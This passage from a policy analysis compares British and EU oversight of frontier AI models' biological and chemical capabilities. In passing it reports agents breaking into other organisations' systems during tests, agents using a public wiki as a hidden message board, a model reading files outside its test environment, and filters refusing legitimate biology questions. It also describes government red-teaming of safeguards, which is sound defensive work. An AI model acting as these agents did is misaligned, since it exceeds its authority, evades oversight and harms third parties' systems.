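The thresholds may be the most important item. Companies set their own risk tiers under the Code, so the AI Office has no common threshold to compare them with. The consortium's thresholds would not bind companies, but they would make it easier for officials to tell a company that its own threshold is too high.

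SecureBio (2026) will supply existing biology tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats they don't cover. It will also have human experts take the tests, so that the Commission can compare the models' scores with theirs. OpenAI's o3 already beat most specialists on the virology test in early 2025, so the Commission would probably learn little from a newer model's high score. The new tests should be more informative, provided the Commission keeps the questions private.

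SecureBio already had a contract for similar work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU will therefore get some of its biology tests from a US government contractor and some of its threat modelling from Britain. This overlap is hard to avoid because few people have these skills, and it may help the three governments compare results. But their tests may share the same blind spots. The arrangement could also cause trouble if the White House, which held up British testing in September, objected to an American group testing American models for the EU.

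The same few people also hold several roles. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI both sit on the scientific panel. They might vote for an alert about a model their own organisations would then help to test. This overlap is a much smaller problem than a tie to an AI company, but it narrows the range of opinion the Commission hears.

The money is modest. If the six lots were equal, each would get €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year. The whole tender, spread over three years, comes to €3 million a year, whereas the British institute has £66 million. (The comparison flatters Britain somewhat, because the institute's budget includes its staff and the tender leaves out the AI Office's.)

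Ten months after the announcement, neither the consortium nor the Commission appears to have published a risk model, a threshold or a test result. The consortium may well have delivered some of these privately, and there are good reasons not to publish a biology test. But outsiders can't yet tell whether the work is on schedule.

The contract also doesn't seem to give the consortium any right to access a company's systems. To compel an evaluation, the Commission would have to appoint the consortium's members as independent experts or have its own staff do the testing. Until they are appointed, the members would need the company's permission or have to use the version that ordinary customers get.

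### The AI Office's own staff

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the end of July. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". The figures of 36 and over 40 may be for the same unit at different times, or may count different people.

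McNeil reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. He didn't say which unit they joined, so it's unclear how many, if any, were added to the evaluation unit's 36. No later count seems to be public. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Lawfare cites, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

For chemical and biological risk, having staff who can tell a good laboratory plan from a bad one matters more than the office's total number of staff. Britain's chem-bio team includes virologists and bacteriologists. The Commission hasn't published a comparable description of its own staff, but the only available detail, an emphasis on cybersecurity, suggests that it will depend heavily on the consortium. The Commission's new lead scientific adviser for model testing, Alessandro Abate, is a computer scientist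 at Oxford.

### The first requests

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. The Office also asked companies with models in the systemic-risk category about their duties under Article 55. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but would not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

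That number probably overstates how many companies had to answer questions about safety, since the Code's drafters intended the safety rules for only 5 to 15 companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by Euractiv, describes safety requests to selected developers and separate copyright requests to more than 30.

The safety requests covered how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Some leading developers apparently received no requests, because the AI Office, which prefers dialogue, was already talking to them.

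By 31 July the companies in talks with the Commission included OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both had disclosed that month that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about OpenAI's case from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

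The talks did not settle the matter, and on 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) gave a fuller account on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

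No question about biological or chemical weapons appears in the public accounts. The requests are secret, though, and the additional questions on Article 55 may have touched on CBRN risk. Questions about external evaluators and monitoring are also indirectly relevant, since a company that ignores its evaluators on cybersecurity may ignore them on biology too. But the reported questions reflect the incidents that prompted this activity, all of which involved hacking.

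The requests have produced no public result so far. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

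That reply also makes it very unlikely that the Commission has tested either company's models under Article 92 over these incidents, and the Commission has announced no such tests of other companies' models. However, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Anthropic had voluntarily offered the agency an earlier Mythos model, so this access was probably voluntary too. ENISA's expertise is in computer security, and there is no sign that it asked either model about biology.

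## Which system gives better information about dangerous capabilities?

Britain's system gives better information about the models it covers, because government scientists run their own tests on them. The EU's system covers more models, but nearly everything the AI Office knows about them comes from the companies. As of December 2026, British officials probably understand what the leading models can do in biology and chemistry better than the Commission does. The gap should narrow if the Commission starts testing models itself.

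### Seven criteria

| Criterion | Britain | European Union | Better at present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Tests before release, if the company agrees | Notice during training, but test results only at release or up to 15 business days later | Britain |
| Depth of access | Often a version with some filters off, through a remote connection | A right to everything the company's employees can use, apparently never exercised | Britain in practice, the EU in law |
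| Expertise | Security-cleared biologists and weapons specialists on staff | Mostly outside contractors | Britain |
| Coverage of companies | Those that agree, with no public list | Every company with a systemic-risk model on the EU market | The EU |
| Independence from the developer | Government staff run the tests, but the company decides what they see | The company runs the tests or picks the testers | Britain |
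| Comparability between models | The same tests for each model | Each company chooses its own tests | Britain |
| What reaches the public | Trends, mostly without model names | Summaries at most | Neither |

A company that learns of a problem before release can still add a filter or postpone the launch. Britain's lead in finding problems that early depends entirely on access to the models, and testers were still working on GPT-6 Astra within days of its launch. The EU does better on early warning because nobody has to tell the British institute that a model is in training.

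On depth of access, the Commission has much the stronger legal claim, but a power that nobody has used produces no test results. (It may still make companies more careful about what they write.)

The difference in expertise is smaller than it appears from staff alone. The institute's employees include weapons inspectors and public health researchers, according to The New York Times, and the AI Office seems to have few such people. But the AI Office's contractors at SecureBio and elsewhere know the subject well. The contractors' main disadvantage is that they have no access to unreleased models unless a company agrees.

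The EU system clearly has better coverage. Even Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has to explain its safety measures to the AI Office, whereas the British government would not say in January whether Meta had shared its latest model.

Independence is harder to judge. British testers design the tests, score them and draw the conclusions, but they depend on the company for access to the model. In the EU, the company also chooses the outside testers. METR (2026), which evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, is unusually open about how such arrangements work. It received no payment and had ten business days of access, half the period that the EU's Code suggests. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Readers can't see any changes Anthropic made, though METR would presumably have refused to approve anything misleading.

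Comparing models requires giving them the same tests. The institute can do this, while the AI Office receives results from whichever tests each company chose. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran exercises with human participants and two groups of automated tests, one for known weapons and one for new ones. OpenAI used a different set for GPT-5.5, with several tests of laboratory troubleshooting and a couple of biological design. An official with both reports could not tell from the scores alone which model was more dangerous. SecureBio's tests are the closest to a common set, since OpenAI's report has a section on them and the Commission's contractors will also use them.

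### What each side could know about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, while British access was interrupted. The company treats the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons, so it is a fair test of both systems.

| Date | AI Security Institute | AI Office | The public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Reportedly no access; earlier tests of related models | Anthropic's Framework, and probably a notice that the model was in training | System cards for earlier models |
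| 22 September | The ordinary version, with safeguards on, and the system card | The system card and at least an interim report | The system card |
| 22 October | Free to receive unreleased models again, but no word on Opus 5.5 | The full Model Report, due by 13 October | No findings on its biology from either government |

The entries for the AI Office show what the rules required, assuming Anthropic put the model on the EU market the day it was released. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission seems to have published when the documents arrived.

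Before the release, the institute had experience of related models. It had tested Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic credited it with cybersecurity tests of Opus 5 in July. It had also missed Mythos 5.1, the model to which Anthropic later compared Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1 has the same parameters as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released for general use on the same day. British testers could therefore use the underlying model from 1 September, but only with Fable's biological safeguards in the way. (The EU's rules presumably covered the underlying model too, even though Europeans could not get the Mythos version.)

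The AI Office should have had Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses for both the EU's Code and a Californian transparency law. It should also have had at least an interim report on Fable 5.1. If Anthropic took all the extra time the Code allows, the full report was not due until 22 September, the day Opus 5.5 came out. The AI Office might then have had no private test results for either model before that day, although the public system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had by then been online for three weeks.

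Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 when it released the model. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 handled extended conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names Frontier Design and METR among the outside testers. METR examined whether the model would speed up AI research, not biological risk. It is unclear from the announcement whether Frontier Design's testing covered biology.

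The card's conclusion on new weapons depends heavily on Anthropic's earlier judgment, held "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold too, partly because it kept several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. If the company was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it may well have been wrong about Opus 5.5 for the same reason. The British institute was well qualified to check, but it had apparently not received a version of either model with relaxed biological safeguards. An outside reviewer, MCNAIR, did look at Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1.

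The resemblance between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 might also have affected what the AI Office received, because Anthropic could have used it to claim the Code's exemption from outside testing for "similarly safe" models. The card's finding of only modest differences between them in chemical and biological tests supports such a claim, but Opus 5.5 also matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many other tests, which would count against it. The public record does not show whether Anthropic tried to use the exemption.

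A month after the release, the AI Office should have known more than the public, because the full Model Report had to include random samples of the model's answers. The Commission had also demanded information from Anthropic after the hacking incidents, but nobody has said whether Anthropic's replies covered Opus 5.5 or biology.

By then the British institute could again receive unreleased models. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that AI minister Kanishka Narayan was "very confident" of testing the latest ones. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither Narayan nor the institute seems to have said whether it went back to test Opus 5.5 with fewer safeguards.

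For up to three weeks after the release, the most detailed document that either government certainly had on the model's biological capabilities was publicly available. The EU then probably received more detail, because the law set a deadline for the full report. Britain had no such deadline, and the institute may never have obtained that detail.

### Who publishes what

In June the institute released part of the software behind its tests, and its reports on cyberattacks name models and give their scores. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, GPT-5.4 52.4 percent and Opus 4.7 48.6 percent. For biology and chemistry, the institute has published trends over several years but apparently no scores for named models.

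The institute's work also appears in companies' system cards, though not clearly in the sections on biology. Besides the cyber tests of Opus 5, the institute has a section in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, among the tests of how the model behaves. By contrast, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has a section on biological tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Evidently, a government body can test a model's biological capabilities and let some account of the work be published.

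The EU requires companies to publish at most a summary of a Model Report, and a summary may not help much. For example, Anthropic publishes short versions of its system cards. In the one for Sonnet 5.5, the company says it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. That is useful, but a scientist would need the full card to judge whether the company is right.

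The public therefore relies mostly on the companies' own cards, which vary a great deal. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that both companies described tests from which they had learned a lot and then withheld the results. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is also public only in redacted form. (One of the models it covers appears simply as "Model 2".)

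A system card also goes out of date, because companies keep adjusting their safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test that tries to measure these changes. Specialists wrote 542 biology questions, including some that a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users and some that it should answer. SecureBio then asked the same models these questions repeatedly.

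Opus 5.5 refused about 99 percent of the dangerous questions throughout October and early November, while the share of harmless or borderline questions it answered rose from 37.3 percent on 29 October to 56.7 percent a week later. Anthropic had evidently relaxed a filter that was blocking legitimate biology. Grok 4.7 got worse, refusing 88.5 percent of the dangerous questions in early October and about 80 percent a month later. Someone who read only the launch documents would not know about either change.

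These scores show what a model refuses when asked directly. They don't show how long its safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker, or what the model could do without them. Still, the scores are independent and cover models from ten developers. SecureBio published them on 12 November, about seven weeks after Opus 5.5 came out.

### How much secrecy is justified

A detailed biology result could help an attacker by showing which parts of a project a model handles well. If the result describes a way round the safeguards, criminals could use it before the company fixes the problem. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test for later models. Some of the institute's questions presumably draw on secret intelligence.

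Defenders can also do less with the information in biology than in cybersecurity. If testers report that a model can find a kind of software flaw, companies can look for that flaw and repair it. There is no equivalent repair for a disease, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and may not exist when somebody needs it.

These are good reasons to withhold questions, answers and methods, but much weaker reasons to withhold a model's name and total score. Anthropic has already said publicly that it treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons, so an attacker would learn little more from a British score of, hypothetically, 60 out of 100. The best objection is that a government ranking would save an attacker the trouble of trying several models. It would, but the help would probably be small, because public rankings of general ability already allow a decent guess at which model would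 help most.

SecureBio has shown that a tester can publicly report roughly how capable a model is in biology without revealing how to misuse it. It tested one unreleased model with the biological content filter switched off. The model beat every human expert score on knowledge tests, and it did well on tasks that involved using software, though no better than other frontier models.

Too much secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. The institute has not published the success rates for its best-known result, on non-experts' written plans, so outsiders still can't properly interpret it. Secrecy also leaves legislators dependent on the companies they might want to regulate. When a company and the institute disagree about a model, Parliament can usually read only the company's account.

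The public might have learned even less if testing had moved entirely to Washington. Ruberry reported in September that concern was growing about the lack of transparency around the Trump administration's framework for AI security.

### Does trust make companies more candid?

Defenders of voluntary testing can argue that companies are more open with scientists who have no power to fine them. An engineer can admit that a filter works badly and ask for help. If that admission could become evidence in an investigation, the company's lawyers will want to check it first, and the testers will get little beyond the documents the law requires. A member of the institute's staff told The New York Times why companies cooperate: "They actually strengthen their system with us."

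If this theory is right, companies should have shared more with Britain than with the EU, and in the spring of 2026 they did. Anthropic, for instance, gave the British institute access to Mythos while the Commission was still asking for it. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, but the companies knew it would soon be able to.

This is only moderate evidence, because fear of fines is one of several possible explanations. The British institute had been testing models for more than two years and had specialists who could give the companies useful findings, while the AI Office had much less to offer. A company might have preferred the British testers even if neither body could ever punish it.

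There is little sign so far of another effect the theory predicts, that companies would become less open after the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and Astra, probably with the companies' consent. Anthropic also included a lot of unflattering information in its card for Mythos 5.1, from the same month. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that the model had read files outside its test environment while an outside partner was examining it.

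The first four months do not fit the strong version of the theory, that legal powers end voluntary cooperation. However, this evidence does not prove that private conversations are as frank as before.

### Do companies hold back bad news?

Critics of voluntary testing worry that companies may share the models they expect to do well and avoid full testing of the others. A company that expects a bad result can plead a tight schedule, offer only the version with all its safeguards, or say nothing. The institute would then test models that seem safer than the full range, and its published trends might understate the danger.

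Anthropic apparently withheld Mythos 5.1 in autumn 2026 because the White House had asked it to, and probably not to hide bad findings. It published its own chemical and biological findings on the day of the release. It had also given the institute early access to Fable 5 in June, and the institute found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic has therefore at least sometimes allowed testing that could produce unfavourable results.

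The evidence that companies are selective is better for smaller decisions. Companies rarely let the institute train a model further, and they choose which test results to publish in a system card. They surely leave some details out for safety reasons, but outsiders can't tell those omissions from ones meant only to avoid embarrassment. The AI Office also had to demand more information than OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their hacking incidents, so a regulator may not get what it needs through voluntary requests, even when companies are cooperating.

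Selective disclosure seems the more serious of the two worries, mainly because Britain has no good way to detect it. A company that leaves a model out of British testing breaks no law, and the public may never find out. Leaving something out of an EU report, by contrast, breaks a commitment, and the company risks a fine if an employee or outside tester reveals the omission.

The British government could easily test the theory by publishing which frontier models the institute did and did not receive before release. This would reveal nothing about biology. Companies with good results would want to be on the list, and an absence would at least prompt questions. As long as the government keeps this information private, a company that holds back a model does little or no damage to its reputation.

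## How far does each system constrain developers?

In law, the EU constrains developers far more than Britain does, because the European Commission can fine a company or order its model off the market and Britain's AI Security Institute can do neither. But the best public evidence of a European government strengthening biological safeguards comes from Britain. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall under its rules for general-purpose models, and the questions it was known to have asked companies were mostly about hacking.

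### What each government can order

British law does not require a company to delay or change a model because of the institute's findings. Officials can only press the company to act. A company that ignored a serious warning would risk its reputation and its relations with the government, but the findings are usually secret, so the public might never learn that it had ignored them. Anthropic broke no British rule when it released Fable 5 in June, although the institute had found ways round the model's safeguards.

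The EU's strongest powers are in Article 93 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a company bring its documentation into compliance, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company that does not comply with a request. Broadly, withdrawing a model means ending its supply, and recalling it means also stopping existing customers from using it. The two have much the same effect for a model that runs only on the company's own servers.

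Under Article 93, the Commission may demand that a company reduce a risk only after testing the model under Article 92 and finding "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 also gives the Commission a general power to make companies comply with their duties, but only those in Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and EU representatives. The duty to assess and reduce biological risk is in Article 55, so the general power doesn't cover it. There is no sign that the Commission has tested any model under Article 92, so it probably can't yet use Article 93 to demand a better biological filter from any company.

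The power to restrict or recall a model doesn't carry the same condition, since the measure only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the rule makes it easier to take a model off the market than to demand a better filter. But a court would presumably want strong evidence before it upheld a recall, and a test would be the obvious way to get it.

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its promises legally binding and close the matter. This may be the most useful part of Article 93. Suppose the Commission's testers get past the biological filters on a model from Tarn, the invented company from earlier. Tarn offers to strengthen the filters within 30 days, and the Commission makes the offer binding. If Tarn then does nothing, it faces a fine. The British institute could find the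 same weakness and Tarn might fix it just as quickly, but if Tarn stopped working on the fix after two weeks, the institute could only ask again.

Neither system requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, as a drug company must before selling a medicine. The Commission can block a release through urgent interim measures, but only if it already has grounds to act. Otherwise the company decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

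### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include giving misleading information, refusing access to a model and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

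Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group, the calculation for a fine in 2026 would be:

0.03 × $403 billion ≈ $12 billion

The maximum EU fine is about 11 days of Alphabet's revenue, but a first fine for a failure such as a badly documented biology test would surely be much lower.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3 percent of turnover exceeds €15 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine would be three-quarters of a year's revenue, compared with 3 percent for Google.

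For some companies, losing the European market would be worse than a fine. Suppose a developer earns all its revenue from one model, a fifth of it in the EU. The maximum fine would equal about 55 days of its European revenue, so it would lose more from a withdrawal lasting over eight weeks. For Google, the fine would be worse, because it would take advertising revenue into account, while a withdrawal would affect only the products that use the model.

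Draft rules from October would also give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A company therefore couldn't escape a fine by stalling for a few months. But the fine might arrive long after everyone had stopped using the model, when it would do more to deter future violations than to fix the original one.

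### Biological safeguards that changed after British tests

The clearest British success was at OpenAI in 2025. From May, the institute tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute repeatedly attacked prototypes and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. The two teams met about once a week until the products came out in July and August.

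The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI made a range of fixes in response. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, the institute's specialists needed sophisticated methods to defeat the safeguards, and their attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded. The test was difficult for the safeguards because the institute had inside information and OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts.

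OpenAI has an obvious interest in telling this story, and it gave no score for the safeguards before and after the work. But its account is unusually specific and reports the AI Security Institute's own opinion. The institute also directed its readers to the post, which it presumably wouldn't have done if it thought the account was wrong.

Other outside testers also looked for weaknesses. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts to get past ChatGPT Agent's safeguards, and that 16 attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI would therefore have found and fixed some problems without the institute, but it would probably have missed others, since few outside testers had the institute's access or could spend months on repeated attacks.

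Anthropic described something similar at the same time. British and American government testers attacked several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4, before and after release, and found a range of weaknesses. One discovery led Anthropic to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards rather than just fix that flaw, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

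This is weaker evidence about the British institute because Anthropic did not say which of the two governments' testers found each weakness. It also did not mention biology, although it had introduced the filters on Opus 4 mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold rise, from one model to another, in the expert effort needed to get past biological safeguards. This is consistent with a real improvement, but the institute did not name the models or attribute the difference to its own tests. In May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards, but no biological results from it seem to be public.

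Voluntary testing can change what companies do, at least when those companies already want better safeguards. No company is publicly known to have postponed a release or given up a product because of the institute's findings. It is much easier for a company to agree to spend some engineering time fixing a filter than to miss a launch date.

The institute can have this influence only if it receives the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that if the institute misses the tests before launch, it cannot influence the safeguards before people start using the model. This happened with Mythos 5.1. A late test is still useful because companies can update filters after a release, as Anthropic did in 2025, but users have the weaker version until the update.

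### What has changed under the EU's rules

The EU's rules have most visibly affected paperwork, such as the Frameworks and Model Reports that signatories of the Code now have to write. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies, took the AI Office's first requests as a sign that it expects companies to have used the grace period to prepare their documents. But there seems to be no public example of a company tightening a biological threshold because of the Code. Signatories send the full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, so they could have made such changes without outsiders knowing.

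At least one company has also reported an incident to the Commission. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September 2026 that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report. The Act requires such reports for serious incidents "without undue delay". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, and the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the public did, according to Cornelißen. The incident had nothing to do with biology, but the report suggests that companies are starting to use a channel that would matter a great deal after a biological near miss, if they chose to report one.

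The sharpest public threat came on 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control and that, in extreme cases, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier was describing what the law allows, not announcing a decision, and his warning was about models that had broken into computer systems rather than biological or chemical risk.

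By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter from several campaign groups urged the EU to move on to evaluating models, removing them from the market and imposing fines, which suggests that the Commission had not yet taken these steps.

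The question about changed practices could eventually produce the missing evidence. If a company replied that it had improved its security because of the Act, the Commission could report this without revealing any secrets. It has not done so yet, perhaps because it is still assessing the answers.

The Commission's enforcement powers may also have influenced Anthropic before they took effect. In spring 2026, when Anthropic had not given EU institutions access to Mythos, Regnier said that the Commission would "ensure" access, if needed, once its powers began in August, IAPP reported. By 11 May Anthropic had met EU officials four or five times without offering to let them inspect or run its models, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5. The approaching deadline may have encouraged Anthropic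 to cooperate, or the company may simply have needed some months to arrange access for a foreign agency.

### Releases delayed or withheld in Europe

Companies sometimes launch their products late in Europe or not at all, as critics of EU regulation often warn. However, the best-known cases from 2026 had causes other than the AI Act's rules on dangerous models.

In June, Apple said it had to postpone the European launch of its assistant Siri AI. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires certain products to work with those of rivals, but the Commission rejected the accusation, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. The dispute was not about biological risk.

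In the same month, an order from the US Department of Commerce cut off Europeans' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of the most capable models in the world. The Commission then argued for wider access to them. It warned that American export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*).

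There seems to be no documented case of a company delaying a frontier model in Europe because of the AI Act's safety rules. Companies don't always explain a late launch, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. But when they think a European law caused a delay, they have good reason to say so publicly, as Apple did, because the delay gives them an argument for weakening the law.

Most leading developers are outside Europe. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics in the European Parliament gave this as a reason to doubt that the EU can shape the AI race. If the EU ordered a model off its market, the order would affect Europeans most directly, but anyone elsewhere could still use the model, including someone planning an attack in Europe. A withdrawal would therefore reduce the biological risk mainly if it persuaded the company to fix its safeguards everywhere.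 That is plausible, because the company would want its European customers back and would have little reason to keep the old safeguards for everyone else.

### Company policies and American rules

AI companies had their own reasons to protect their models against biological misuse. OpenAI put strong biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent because it classified the model as "High" capability under its own policy. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model was dangerous. The British institute then helped make those safeguards harder to defeat, but OpenAI would have put them in place anyway.

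The timing also makes it hard to give the EU much credit for that case. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) came out on 17 July, about two weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply and more than a year before the Commission could enforce them. The rules may still have had some influence, because OpenAI knew they were coming.

Anthropic also chose the safeguards for its own models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters, but Anthropic gave Fable extra safeguards against biological and cyber misuse because it was releasing that version to the public. When those safeguards take effect, Fable performs about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic used its own CB-1 threshold to choose the biological protections for Sonnet 5.5.

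California's transparency law, SB 53, makes it even harder to isolate the effect of EU law. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of their models helping with biological and chemical weapons. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the EU's. But Anthropic uses one framework to comply with both laws, so nobody can tell from the document which law led to a given sentence.

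On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The commitment follows from an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. It can't explain safeguards from 2025, but it will further complicate the comparison between the British and EU systems. If biological safeguards improve in 2027, either the US commitment or the EU rules could be responsible.

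| Change | Main cause | Credit to Britain | Credit to the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI puts strong biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Its own risk threshold | Little | Little |
| OpenAI makes those safeguards harder to defeat, 2025 | Repeated outside testing | Substantial | Little |
| Anthropic redesigns its filters, 2025 | British and American government tests | Shared with the US | None visible |
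| Anthropic adds biological safeguards to Fable 5, 2026 | Its own policy | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI files an incident report, 2026 | Probably the AI Act | None visible | Probably most |
| Europeans lose access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 2026 | An American order | None | None |

British testing has improved some biological safeguards, but it had little to do with why they exist. EU rules have led developers to produce new reports and documents, but the rules' effect on the safeguards themselves is still unknown.

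This may understate the effects of EU law, some of which would be invisible. A company that has signed the Code can't quietly drop its biological safeguards when a competitor releases a model without them, because it would have to explain the change to the AI Office and risk an investigation. If the Act works mainly by preventing companies from abandoning their own policies, there will be little evidence of its effect until competition gives one of them a strong reason to try.

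### What the constraint costs

No reliable public figure appears to exist for what the EU's safety rules cost a frontier developer. As a rough guide to the scale of testing, OpenAI earlier reported more than 5,000 hours of work across three campaigns to test its biological safeguards, or nearly three years for one full-time person. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million, excluding the engineers who fixed the problems and the lawyers who would now review the reports. A leading AI company can easily afford that, but a small company that unexpectedly entered the systemic-risk category might struggle.

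The British system costs taxpayers more than the EU system and companies less. The whole British institute costs £66 million a year. Companies still have to provide engineers. OpenAI built special configurations for the British testers, and Anthropic was in daily contact with government testers at critical times.

Companies may worry more about delay than cost. The EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, so a company that started them only after finishing its model would lose about a month. A company that planned ahead could lose much less time by running them alongside its other preparations. In Britain, a company that is short of time can release its model without waiting for tests, though this may upset the institute.

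Lost access has been the best-documented downside so far. The British institute, for example, had no access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days. However, the US government caused most of the lost access.

Strong safeguards also hinder legitimate scientists, no matter who asks for them. A vaccine researcher whose question sets off Fable 5's filters gets an answer about as good as an older model's. SecureBio's repeated tests of Opus 5.5 suggest that at least some of this hindrance is avoidable, since Anthropic relaxed a filter without a noticeable increase in dangerous answers. A regulator that measured only how often a model refused dangerous questions would give companies no reason to make such improvements.

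## Which dangerous models does each system miss?

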